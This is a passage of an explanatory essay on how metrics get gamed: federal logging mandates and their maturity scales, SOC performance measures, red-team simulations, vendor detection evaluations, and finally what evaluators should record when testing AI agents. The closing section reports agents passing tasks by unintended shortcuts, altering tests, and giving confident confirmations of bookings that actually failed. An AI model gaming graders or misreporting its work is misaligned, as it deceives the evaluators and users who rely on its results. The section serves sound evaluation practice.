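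Agencies probably ended up in the bottom tier because the work cost more than they could pay for in two years. Their low ratings aren't evidence of gaming, since M-21-31 had agencies assess their own maturity, and an agency manipulating its assessment would be unlikely to rate itself so low.

The agencies did better on another target, with 16 of the 23 reporting by the same month that they had EDR software on at least 80% of their machines. That target was easier because it allowed for gaps, and CISA had set aside $257 million to help agencies with EDR and a related monitoring programme. The comparison suggests that money and a realistic threshold helped, although installing one type of software is also simpler than setting up dozens of logs.

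The three agencies in tier 3 were the Department of Agriculture, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. Officials at the first two credited work begun before M-21-31, while those at the third credited close work with their SIEM supplier and a better licence. Reaching tier 3 may therefore reflect how well organised an agency already was more than the effect of the memorandum.

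### What the tiers hid

Agency officials complained to GAO that the requirements were "all or nothing". If a single system fell short of tier 1, the whole agency was in tier 0. One official's agency had completed 98% of the tier 1 requirements and was still rated "not effective", the same rating as an agency that had barely started.

Under a rule like this, an agency that is 98% finished can improve its rating only by finishing the last 2%, which will often be old equipment that is hard to log and may not matter much. An agency that is 40% finished can't feasibly do enough to change its rating before the deadline, so the rating gives it no reason to do more. CISA's December 2022 guidance told agencies to decide where logs would be most useful and to start with their most valuable systems. This was sensible, but following it didn't improve an agency's rating until the agency had also finished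 its least valuable systems. According to Nextgov, the guidance was also meant to help agencies reach the lowest baseline in time for OMB's reviews.

An agency's tier could be a poor guide to which attacks its logs would expose. In 2023, a mailbox log at the State Department exposed the theft of email from Microsoft's cloud. The Commerce Department lacked that log, yet two months after the discovery both departments were in tier 0.

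This criticism applies more to the score than to the list. M-21-31 put Microsoft's "advanced audit features", which included the mailbox log, at the highest criticality. The tier 1 deadline was August 2022, about nine months before the theft began. If Commerce had met that one requirement, it would have had the records. But the tiers did not show that State had the log, which had just caught a serious intrusion, or that Commerce lacked it.

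The Justice Department was in tier 0 ("not effective") for logging, yet its inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, had rated its incident response 5 out of 5 for the 2022 financial year. The two ratings cover different things, so both could be right, but a reader who saw only "not effective" could easily conclude too much from it.

GAO nevertheless told 19 agencies to implement the logging requirements in full. It argued that they would otherwise be more likely to lack the information needed to detect and investigate attacks. That is plausible, but GAO audited only whether agencies met the requirements, not whether those in higher tiers caught more attacks. As of May 2026, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence to close them. It will now check them against the new memorandum.

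### The 2026 replacement

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14) rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. OMB credited the old memorandum with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but criticised "the retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". It said such requirements had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

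OMB gave no figures for how many attacks agencies had caught because of M-21-31, or how many they would catch under its replacement. Nobody seems to have shown that either memorandum improves detection. Agencies reported 30,659 incidents in fiscal year 2022, but such counts can't show whether detection has improved, because they rise both when there are more attacks and when agencies notice more of them.

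M-26-14 requires agencies to log for two purposes. The first is continuous monitoring, which means spotting suspicious activity as it happens and responding quickly. The second is hunting and investigation, which covers searching for intruders and working out what they did after a known or suspected break-in.

The minimum retention period is shorter than before. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months, so that analysts can run detection rules on them immediately, and retrievable for a year, though retrieval may first require steps such as copying them out of cold storage. A year would have been long enough for an agency to investigate the SolarWinds update, although the earliest records would have been in the slower storage. It would not be long enough for an intrusion that went unnoticed for 18 months, which is a real possibility according to the international guidance.

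The long list of required logs has gone. Agencies must instead collect whatever supports 11 activities, most of which amount to questions that an investigator would ask:

- Who carried out an operation?
- Which network addresses did a connection run between?
- What did someone open, change or destroy?
- Who gained or lost privileges?
- Which devices did someone add, remove or modify?
- How much data did an incident affect, and what kind?
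- How did the attacker get in and move around?

The other activities are following up warnings from security tools, looking for known signs of attack, looking for unusual behaviour, and raising automatic alerts for all of the above. Choosing logs to support these activities is closer to choosing them by the decisions they could change. An agency can leave out the spam dictionary unless it helps with one of these activities.

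OMB also introduced a new scale, with five elements and levels from 0 to 4:

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assets in the central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of inventoried assets with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of baseline requirements with useful alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
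| Retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Also searchable for 3 months | Also searchable for 6 months |
| Protection of logs | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Also encrypted in transit and checked for changes | Also strict control of access and disposal |

A system's overall level is the lowest of the five levels it received. Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency can show that 98% of its systems are at Level 1. The all-or-nothing rule still applies to each system, but no longer to the agency's overall score.

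### Easier ways up the scale

Agencies have to reach Level 3 but not Level 4, and Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs, while the memorandum elsewhere sets a minimum of six. Sean Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, warns that an agency can reach the "Advanced" level and still break the six-month rule. He works for Swish, which sells assessments of readiness for M-26-14, so he has an interest in finding complications, but he is right about this one. A manager who looks only at the level on the dashboard would probably not notice the violation.

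The alert element has a different weakness, because it rises as alerts cover more of the baseline requirements, and a simple, noisy rule for each requirement might be enough. OMB requires the alerts to be "actionable", and from Level 2 up, agencies must also evaluate and tune their detections. These conditions help, but they are much harder to check than a percentage.

The element is also easy to misread. The notes to *The LRA is Here and the Clock is Ticking!* (2026), an episode of Swish's podcast The GIST of Govt IT, give the Level 1 threshold as "50% of logs producing actionable alerts". OMB measures the share of requirements that alerts cover, and places agencies below 50% at Level 1. An agency that tried to get alerts from half its logs would produce far more than its analysts could handle.

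Because agencies report by system, they can also raise their percentage by splitting systems. Suppose an agency has ten systems and reports 60% because six are at Level 3. If it splits one of those six into five smaller systems, all at Level 3, it can report 10 out of 14, or 71%, without logging anything new. This may be rare, since redrawing the boundaries of a government system takes paperwork. But when the percentage jumps, someone should check whether the number of systems has changed.

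### CISA's guide and the agency plans

OMB left the details to CISA, whose Logging Reference Architecture came out on 20 August 2026. CISA (2026) described it as an "outcome-driven guide" to help agencies write the logging plans that M-26-14 requires. Barmettler reports that agencies should start from the security outcomes they need, then decide which data to collect, how to move it, how to protect it, and how to check that it all works.

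The guide includes two self-assessments, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. One checks whether the design decisions in a logging plan make sense. The other checks whether the logging works in practice:

- Can analysts use the logs?
- Do they arrive in time, with enough detail?
- Do the protections work?
- Would anyone notice if the logging got worse?

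The second self-assessment goes further than the coverage percentage. CISA warns that a fully connected source can still be useless if its records arrive late, lack important fields or have unreliable timestamps. For coverage, OMB requires logs to be searchable, retrievable and gathered "in a timely manner", but it does not define "timely" or require the fields to contain anything useful. A server that sends records with blank usernames might therefore count as covered.

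However, OMB's deadlines apply to the levels. An agency short of time has good reason to connect another hundred machines before checking whether the first hundred are sending anything useful. The agencies also assess themselves, as English ambulance trusts did when many of them "corrected" their response times. Agencies won't necessarily cheat, but an outsider should test a sample of the logs.

Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November 2026 and must reach Level 1 by 18 December, Level 2 by mid-February 2027 and Level 3 by early July. As of early December, there seems to be no public count of how many plans have arrived. If many are late, the old memorandum's history is a reason to check budgets and staffing before suspecting evasion.

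### Coverage of what?

The two percentages at the top of OMB's table have different denominators. An agency calculates coverage as a share of the assets in its inventory, not of all its assets. If a system has 1,000 assets, of which 900 are in the inventory and 810 have the required logs, its inventory figure is 90% (900/1,000) and its coverage figure is also 90% (810/900). Both figures are at Level 3, but only 81% of the system's assets have the required logs.

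In general, if every logged asset is in the inventory,

real coverage = inventory share × coverage share

A system that only just meets both thresholds therefore has real coverage of 35% at Level 1, 64% at Level 2, 81% at Level 3 and about 90% at Level 4.

Someone could raise the coverage figure without logging anything more by deleting 50 unlogged assets from the inventory. Coverage would rise to 810/850, or 95%, which is Level 4, but the inventory figure would fall to 85%, which is Level 2. Because the system's overall level is that of its lowest element, it would drop from Level 3 to Level 2. OMB has in effect paired two measures so that cheating on one shows up in the other.

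This works only if the agency knows that it has 1,000 assets. Suppose it believes it has 940, because nobody has found the other 60. The inventory figure starts at 900/940, or 96%. If someone deletes the 50 unlogged assets from both the inventory and the estimated total, perhaps by listing them as retired, the inventory figure becomes 850/890, still above 95%. Coverage is also above 95%, so both elements are now at Level 4, although the real coverage is still 81%.

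The pairing can also lower a system's rating when someone does honest work. In the original system, 900 of the 1,000 assets are in the inventory. If a careful engineer finds 60 of the missing 100, and none of them has any logging yet, the inventory figure rises to 96% but coverage falls to 810/960, or 84%. The system drops to Level 2 even though the agency now knows more about its network. With a deadline approaching, a manager might well ask the engineer to wait until next month to add the devices.

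Reporting logged assets as a share of the best estimate of the total would avoid this. That share is 81% in the original example, and it stays at 81% whether someone deletes the 50 assets or adds the 60. The agency would still want the two separate figures to tell whether it needs to find more devices or connect the ones it has found.

This measure needs an estimate of the total that does not come from the inventory. OMB suggests using hardware and software management data to check whether logging covers everything, but those tools also supply the inventory, so the check may miss the same devices the inventory does. The GIST of Govt IT recommends comparing the IT inventory with the property book, the agency's record of the equipment it owns. It also suggests listening passively for industrial devices, some of which are too fragile to scan. A property book will probably leave out cloud servers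 and contractors' devices, so an agency should use more than one source.

An auditor doesn't have to check every entry. Suppose an auditor picks 200 working devices at random from the property book and finds 180 of them in the inventory. That suggests an inventory share of about 90%, if devices in the property book are no easier to find than the rest. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish Level 2 from Level 3 with a sample of this size, but could easily catch an agency that reported 95% and had only 80%.

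## Measuring a security team without weakening it

Most managers of security operations centres (SOCs) have to account for their analysts' work, and ticketing software supplies plenty of numbers for doing so. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the numbers they usually choose do real damage. In a 2026 blog post, *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?*, he argued against four common measures and said that having no metrics is better than having bad ones. Risky Bulletin's *UK NCSC blasts SOC metrics* quotes him as saying that the NCSC has seen promising SOCs "rendered entirely ineffective through poor choice and application of metrics". This account from an agency that advises SOCs doesn't show how common the problem is, but anyone can check the reasoning.

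### Four measures to avoid

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chismon thinks that measuring analysts by how many tickets they process or how quickly they close them encourages them to close tickets as false positives instead of investigating. Checking how often an analyst's verdicts are right would not help much, because real attacks are so rare that an analyst who closes every ticket unread will nearly always be right. Risky Bulletin adds that staff who hurry through false positives come to see alerts as a waste of time. They could easily still think so after the bonuses for closing tickets end.

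Counting the detection rules a team writes encourages analysts to write more rules, including bad ones, as in the earlier example of the team that wrote 200 in a month.

Measuring a security team by the volume of logs it collects rewards it for keeping whatever takes up the most space. According to Help Net Security, Chismon warns that this can create a false sense of coverage and shorten the time a SOC keeps useful data. Suppose a SOC has room for 100 terabytes and collects one terabyte a day, so it can look back 100 days. If it adds a terabyte a day of video-streaming traffic, the volume it collects doubles, but it can look back only 50 days.

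Chismon expects managers to track numbers like ticket counts to monitor the week-by-week health of the service. But he says they should not report the counts outwards, "or arguably inwards, to the SOC analysts", in case the counts drive the wrong activities. A manager can watch the ticket count as long as it never becomes a target. The advice about analysts fits the experiments in which people began to treat a measure as the goal after merely seeing it. It is hard to follow, though, because analysts can usually see their own queue, and a manager who mentions the count in two meetings running has probably given them the impression that it matters.

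### Eleven student analysts

Gwavava and Morin, in *Mismatched SOCs* (2025), compared ticket figures with a manager's opinion of the same people. The researchers, both at the University of Tulsa, studied a student-run university SOC with 11 part-time junior analysts. They ranked the analysts on four indicators and added up the ranks:

- average time from opening a ticket to closing it
- number of tickets closed
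- tickets handled, with more credit for severe ones
- average time spent on false positives

They also interviewed the SOC manager and the university's chief information security officer for about an hour each, and drew nine expectations for analysts from the interviews: work ethic, learning, problem solving, technical proficiency, curiosity, collaboration, communication, accountability and openness to feedback. The SOC manager then rated each analyst on all nine, from −2 (strongly disagree that the analyst meets the expectation) to 2 (strongly agree).

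| Analyst | Rank on indicators | Rank on rating | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| F | 2 | 9 | −7 | 49 |
| D | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| K | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| G | 6 | 11 | −5 | 25 |
| E | 7 | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| I | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| J | 11 | 4 | 7 | 49 |

Analyst H came first on both, but the two analysts with the worst indicators, B and J, were second and fourth on the manager's rating. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the whole table. It is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 247, and there are n = 11 analysts, so

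ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 247) / (11 × 120) ≈ −0.12

Giving tied analysts the average of the ranks they share changes the correlation to about −0.07. With either method, the indicators did not predict the rating in this group. But eleven people is a very small sample, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

The published ranks contain information that the paper doesn't discuss. Every analyst has the same rank for closing time as for time spent on false positives, so the total counts speed twice. The two ticket counts also produce similar rankings. Speed alone has a correlation of about −0.5 with the manager's rating, so faster analysts tended to get worse ratings. The number of tickets closed has a correlation of about 0.2. The result for speed is what we would expect if Chismon is right, but chance would produce a correlation at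 least that strong, in either direction, about one time in nine.

Gwavava and Morin conclude that the indicators accurately measure technical proficiency and miss everything else. Their own ratings don't support the claim about technical proficiency. The four analysts with the worst indicators all got a 1 for it, the highest mark anyone received, while F, who tied for second on the indicators, got −1.

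The paper also says that analysts appear to have an incentive to abandon the SOC's goals in pursuit of better scores. They may well have one, but the data can't show whether anyone acted on it, because the researchers did not compare the analysts' behaviour before and after the indicators began to matter, or with that of a similar team without indicators. Analyst K, for example, closed tickets fastest but handled few of them, and few severe ones. Gwavava and Morin suggest that K may have picked easy tickets. K may instead have been a weaker analyst whose colleagues kept difficult cases away from them, which would give the same figures.

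The study shows a mismatch between two measures, but neither one measures how well analysts catch attacks. None of the nine expectations covers this, so a friendly, curious analyst who missed every intruder could get an excellent rating. Nobody tested whether B and J were better at finding intruders than F.

### Time to detect

Chismon makes an exception for time to detect and time to respond. He recommends these measures because he thinks what matters is whether a SOC detects and responds to attacks promptly. They are much closer to that goal than a ticket count. An intruder the SOC finds after ten minutes can usually do less harm than one it finds after ten weeks.

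They are also already popular. ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which organisations judged their SOCs mainly by average times to detect and respond, while false-positive rates and cost per incident were secondary. Kaspersky complains that organisations rarely check whether they are detecting the right threats. The company sells SOC consulting, so it gains if readers agree, but the complaint is fair. As a routine statistic about real attacks, time to detect has at least four problems.

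The most basic problem is that there is too little data. Help Net Security reports Chismon's own caveat that an attack should very rarely get past an organisation's other defences. Suppose a SOC handles two real intrusions a year and its detection times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. Even if the SOC's ability never changes, the average detection times for any two years will differ by at least a factor of two just over half the time. A manager who praised or blamed the team for such a change would mostly be reacting to luck.

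Time to detect is also hard to measure because investigators may never learn when an attack began. In the Microsoft email theft, the published start date depended on how long the logs lasted. Software tends to avoid this problem by measuring a different interval. The monitoring company Datadog defines time to detect in its product as the time from the log entry that triggers an alert to the alert itself. If an intruder has been inside for 40 days before doing anything that a rule recognises, and the alert follows 20 seconds later, the dashboard will show 20 seconds. This figure is a useful check on the software's speed, but a board member will probably read it as the time from break-in to detection.

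Averages are also easily distorted. If a SOC detects nine intrusions after an hour each and a tenth after 200 days, its mean time to detect is about 20 days, which is far from the actual time for any of them. The median is one hour, which is accurate for nine of the intrusions but hides the one that probably did the most damage.

The fourth and worst problem is that undetected attacks never enter the average time to detect. Suppose a SOC catches four intrusions in two hours each and misses six. It reports an average of two hours. The next year it again catches four in two hours each, but it also starts searching old logs and finds an intruder who has been there for 300 days. The average rises to 60 days, although the team has improved. If the manager's bonus depends on the average, the easiest way to protect the bonus is to avoid searching old logs. The NCSC has since recommended this kind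 of search in *Why threat hunting should matter to every board* (November 2026), on the grounds that monitoring alone cannot detect every threat.

Under pressure, a team can also go back to measuring time to close and call it time to detect. Google Cloud warns against equating time to detect with the time taken to address an alert, because analysts will miss things if managers push them to address alerts faster. A post on its community site mentions an unnamed SOC that became very good at handling alerts quickly and then proved helpless in a real attack, though this is only an anecdote.

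A security team can lower its time to respond by disconnecting a machine at the first alert, without investigating. If 99 alerts in 100 are false, the team will interrupt 99 people's work for each intruder it stops.

### Simulated attacks

Most of these problems disappear when testers working for the organization launch the attacks. The testers know how many attacks there were and when each began, so the calculation includes the ones the SOC missed. Chismon recommends both red teaming, in which testers attack covertly as an intruder would, and purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together openly. He thinks red teaming is more realistic but purple teaming is often better value, because testers who don't have to hide can try more routes into the network. However, purple teaming can't show whether a tired analyst would have noticed an alert without being told to expect it.

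Suppose a SOC faces ten simulated attacks. It finds six within a day and a seventh after 20 days, but never finds the other three. The mean time to detect is undefined, because three attacks have no detection time. The share found within a day is 60%, and undetected attacks lower it. The median is also usable. More than half of the attacks were found within a day, so the median is under a day however long the three undetected attacks would have taken to find.

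In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous red-team tests, one at a government organisation and one at a water organisation. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that CISA got into both by sending employees deceptive emails. Three people at the water organisation clicked on a malicious link, and its SOC isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

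The government organisation never detected the attack by CISA's testers. The testers had access to the SOC staff's email and could see low- and medium-severity alerts about their own activity arriving without anyone acting on them. Thousands of false positives, some at higher severity, had obscured the real alerts. The organisation could still have had an excellent score for log coverage or rules written, because it had the right records and its software had raised the right alerts. Average time to detect would not have revealed the failure either, because it leaves out attacks that are never detected.

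The water organisation's times were very good, but they covered only the first stage. Once the SOC had blocked the testers, CISA asked insiders who knew about the exercise to give the testers the access they would have had without the block. The testers then reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources. The next detection in CISA's account came at a gateway to the industrial network. In *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, Paganini (2026) stresses that both organisations lost full control of their domains, the systems that manage users and computers. A manager who reported only "2, 10 and 20 minutes" would leave out an important weakness.

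Some tests end before the SOC finds anything. In a programme called SILENTSHIELD, CISA runs unannounced simulations of a long attack by a foreign state and measures how long the intruders could stay on the network. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, the testers spent five months on one agency's network before revealing themselves, even though they had begun imitating clumsier attackers in the hope of being noticed. The agency's time to detect was therefore more than five months, and recording it as exactly five would understate it.

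Simulations are still a sample, and often a small one. If a SOC finds 14 of 20 simulated attacks within a day, its score is 70%, but its true rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Automation lets a team run far more simulations, without necessarily covering more kinds of attack. Running the same few thousand simulations at many companies would produce a large total but reveal little about attacks outside that set. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) draws on more than 338 million simulations. The 37% measures blocking, not whether a person noticed, and Picus sells simulation software.

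A SOC can also rehearse for the test. It can put its best analysts on duty during the week of the exercise, write rules for the testers' favourite tools, or hire a firm known for going easy on its clients. Even an honest team will tend to fix the routes the testers used last time. If the testers use them again, the score will rise by more than the SOC's ability to catch a real intruder. Keeping the dates secret and changing the methods makes rehearsal harder. Getting better at noticing intruders is the easiest honest way to prepare, and unlike closing tickets unread, it is also what the manager wants.

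### Certificates, reports and morale

Chismon also suggests several ways to improve and monitor a SOC, including tracking the training that analysts complete and the threat reports they read. His own objection to ticket counts applies to some of these measures, because an analyst whose pay depended on the number would have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it.

The number of reports read is easy to inflate, because an analyst can mark a report as read with one click, which takes even less effort than closing a ticket. Chismon's full suggestion is to track reports "read and actioned". Counting the reports actioned is much better, because a colleague can look at the new rule or search that followed. But a team that has to act on every report will write some pointless rules.

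Certificates are harder to fake because somebody else marks the exam, and they show that an analyst knew the material that day. A course on the SOC's own tools is probably worth the money. But if certificates became a target, analysts would choose the easiest ones to get, and passing would be a weaker sign that they can catch attacks, as in the earlier exam example.

Completeness of documentation, another suggested measure, has become easier to increase as language models have improved. An analyst can use one to produce 20 pages about a hacking group in a few minutes without learning anything about it. The manager could instead ask the analyst to explain over lunch how the group would attack the organization's network.

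Chismon also recommends hard limits on false positives when a SOC decides whether a detection rule is suitable. This makes sense for a single rule, because someone then has to improve it or drop it. As a target for the whole team, it would reward deleting rules, since deleting them all would bring false positives to zero. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* says that detection accuracy means little unless it is considered alongside time to detect. If few alerts are real but the team finds attacks quickly, it may be able to make the rules stricter without losing much speed.

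Chismon most values hunting for intruders based on a theory about how they might attack, but this activity is also the hardest to count. He says that analysts often find nothing, and that the real output is their better understanding and the alerts they propose afterwards. Rewarding analysts for intruders found would therefore penalize most good hunts, while rewarding them for hunts completed would lead to short ones.

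Job satisfaction is worth monitoring. The NCSC regards persistently low morale as a sign that something in the culture or management needs fixing, so job satisfaction is more useful as an alert than as a score. If the manager's bonus depended on the results, analysts might feel obliged to say they were happy. Log coverage is the last of Chismon's suggestions that is easy to quantify, but someone can improve the percentage by shrinking the inventory, as in the federal scheme described earlier.

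Most of Chismon's suggestions describe what a good SOC does, and a manager who discusses them with the team may learn a lot. They would work poorly in a bonus scheme, but he does not propose that.

### When detection scores became advertisements

Companies that sell security software face the same kind of pressure as analysts, with more money at stake. MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, tests their products in a programme called ATT&CK Evaluations. It imitates known attackers step by step and publishes what each product detected. MITRE does not rank the vendors, but they can turn the results into a percentage and advertise it.

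Palo Alto Networks advertised "100% technique-level detections" in two evaluations in a row, without delays or configuration changes. This meant that its product had identified the attacker's technique at every scored step. The product might still miss other attacks, because an evaluation covers only some techniques and only some ways of carrying them out.

Techzine reports that a high score was remarkable in two earlier rounds with about 30 participants each, and that a product that detected less than three quarters of the steps clearly needed work, but that high scores later became routine. This is Strathern's version of the law, as in her example of the 2.1 degree. The products may really have improved, in which case the programme did some good, but a buyer could no longer use the scores to choose between them.

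A detection score also leaves out how many alerts a product raises. If two products each detect all 80 steps of an attack, but one raises 90 alerts and the other 9,000, both vendors can truthfully advertise 100% detection. The second product could still leave its customers in the position of the government organisation that CISA tested.

MITRE tried to fix this in its 2024 round by reporting on efficiency and false-positive rates (SDxCentral, 2024). Techzine reports that MITRE also mixed much more harmless noise with the attacks to bring the test closer to real defence. In Techzine's view, the idea was sound but MITRE made several mistakes in setting up the round. The new figures covered what a perfect detection score had left out, so a product could no longer do well on every published figure just by raising more alerts. In the 2025 round, MITRE went further and rebalanced the detection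 test to favour precise alerts that give analysts useful context.

Meanwhile, the number of participating vendors fell from 19 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Only eight of the 19 came back, and the other three in 2025 were new to the list. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks as notable absences, and suggests that some vendors had put their own product work first. Palo Alto Networks gave much the same reason when it announced its withdrawal.

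There is little evidence beyond the timing that the vendors withdrew to avoid a harder test. Still, a company with two perfect scores has little to gain from a third and something to lose from a lower one. As a voluntary test gets better at revealing faults, vendors have more reason to stay away, and the remaining results then come from an unrepresentative group.

For the 2026 round of its programme, MITRE promised consistency, rigour and more dialogue with vendors and practitioners, and the security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others had joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British firm SE Labs, as MITRE's evaluations faced changes. Having two programmes could help buyers, because a product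 tuned for one test may do badly on the other, but it could also let each vendor advertise whichever result looks better. Buyers should ask for both results and for the number of alerts the product raised.

### Asking for money

SOC managers need figures to support their budget requests, despite the objections above to most of the numbers they could report. A finance director choosing between three more analysts and a new warehouse needs more than a manager's assurance. Without figures, the money may go to whichever manager is most persuasive. In the student SOC, a manager who relied on impressions alone would have favoured B over F, with no check on whether that was fair.

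Ticket counts are useful because they measure workload. Suppose a SOC receives 300 tickets a day, and a proper investigation takes 12 minutes on average. That is 60 hours of work. If an analyst can spend six hours a day on tickets, the SOC needs ten analysts on duty. With seven, it will leave 90 tickets a day unread or rush through all of them. Fluency Security's *Run Your SOC like an MSSP* similarly argues that the speed of a single ticket hardly matters if the SOC can't keep up with all of them. Fluency sells security software, but its point supports a manager's case for more staff better than a ranking of analysts would.

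This conflicts with Chismon's advice not to report ticket counts outwards. A reasonable compromise is to use the team's total in a staffing estimate when the budget is due, but never to publish it as a monthly score or break it down by person. Because a team that wants more staff gains from having more tickets, the manager should also show which rules the tickets come from. If one noisy rule produces 100 of the 300, fixing it would save 20 hours a day, or more than three analysts' work, and would cost far less than hiring them.

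The estimate shows how busy the SOC is, but not whether it works. To show that, the manager can report the share of simulated attacks that the team found within a day, along with the number of attacks, how the testers chose them and which ones the team missed. Repeating the exercise after the new analysts arrive would give the finance director some idea of what the money bought. But with only 20 attacks each time, even a rise from 70% to 90% could be luck, so the list of missed attacks will often be more informative than the percentage.

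## What to record when evaluating an AI system

A security operations center (SOC) that tests itself with simulated attacks can review each one it missed, but an AI evaluation often ends in a single percentage that nobody can check later unless the evaluator saved enough detail. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly use tools such as a web browser or a command line until they finish a task or give up. A program called a scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools, and a grader decides whether each attempt passed. A fault in any of these can produce a score that looks normal.

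### Start from the claim

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks in which it has to break into a test computer. People could use that score to support several claims:

- The agent can find and exploit security flaws. This may be false if it looked up the answers.
- It is better than last month's agent. This may be false if last month's agent had less time.
- The other 30 tasks are beyond it. This may be false if it refused to try them or a tool was missing.

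The evaluator should write down the claim, ask what could make it false despite the score, and save whatever would reveal that. The following records cover most cases:

| Record | What to keep | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version, provider, date, reasoning effort, limits on tokens and time | The provider changed the model; two agents ran under different conditions |
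| Prompts and scaffold | Every instruction and the version of the code | Leaked answers; missing or conflicting rules |
| Tool calls and results | Commands, web addresses, files opened, error messages | The agent looked up the answer; a tool crashed |
| Final state of the environment | Changed files and database entries | The agent reported work it had not done, or altered the tests |
| Grader's verdict | Raw output, reasons, version of the grader | The grader accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones |
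| All runs | Failures, repeats, crashes and abandoned attempts | Someone reported only the luckiest run |
| Tokens, time and cost | Totals for each attempt | One agent won by spending more; another ran into a limit |

A model's name is often not enough to identify it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace the model behind the same web address without telling anyone. Resellers can also offer differently compressed versions of a model under the same name.

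Evaluators can run the same benchmark with different settings without noticing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST had been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted.

Evaluators can tell from the prompts whether an agent broke a rule or was never given one. In another benchmark, CVE-Bench, agents are meant to exploit a particular software flaw, for example to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. CAISI's prompt had not required agents to use the flaw, so CAISI added that rule.

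Logs should include tool results as well as tool calls. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful behaviour in which error messages included the name of a folder, "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers discovered the problem only later.

An agent's final message is poor evidence that it did the work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service runs that end in a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. The booking database would show the failure.

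The code that generated the tasks can matter too. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent must work out from data which variables cause which. The generator always listed causes before their effects. A method that exploited this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, and the submitted code didn't look suspicious to someone who didn't know about the order.

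Graders make mistakes that are easy to spot once someone has the reasons for their grades. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists several mistakes made by graders that search an answer for the correct phrase. If the correct answer is "Paris", such a grader may pass an agent that writes "it is not Paris" or lists every capital in Europe. Shao and colleagues found a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission.

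Repeated runs show how much of a score is due to chance, but few researchers report this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Calculating either requires a record of all the runs, including failed attempts.

Cost can change which agent someone would choose. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues ran two combinations of model and scaffold that scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Elapsed time is less reliable when hundreds of agents run at once, because providers limit how many requests they will answer.

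### Seventy passes out of 100

Say someone reads the transcripts of the agent that passed 70 of 100 tasks. Twelve of the passes came by unintended routes, such as finding the solution online. Five of the 30 failures happened because the environment was broken, so the agent never had a fair chance. That leaves 58 sound passes and 25 sound failures, and several ways to count them:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
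|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict from the grader | 70/100 | 70% |
| Count unintended passes as failures | 58/100 | 58% |
| Count unintended passes as failures and leave out broken tasks | 58/95 | 61% |
| Leave out unintended passes and broken tasks | 58/83 | 70% |
| Accept unintended passes and leave out broken tasks | 70/95 | 74% |

The fairest figure for the claim that the agent can do the tasks as designed is probably 61%. It has not shown that it can do the 12 tasks properly, and it did not get a fair attempt at the other five.

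A real intruder doesn't have to follow the benchmark's rules, so someone worried about real attacks might prefer the 74% figure, but only if the shortcuts would also exist outside the test. For example, CAISI once found that agents had discovered a solution in a configuration file that someone had included by accident, which is little evidence that they could break into a bank.

Leaving out both groups gives 70% again, but it assumes that the agent would have done as well on the 17 excluded tasks as on the other 83. If agents mostly take shortcuts on tasks they can't do properly, this rule removes the hard tasks and makes the agent look better than it is.

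The raw count doesn't show how many passes were unintended, because an agent with 70 intended passes would have the same count. It can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent passes 64 of the same tasks, two of them by unintended routes. The first agent leads 70 to 64 on the raw count, but trails 58 to 62 if unintended passes count as failures.

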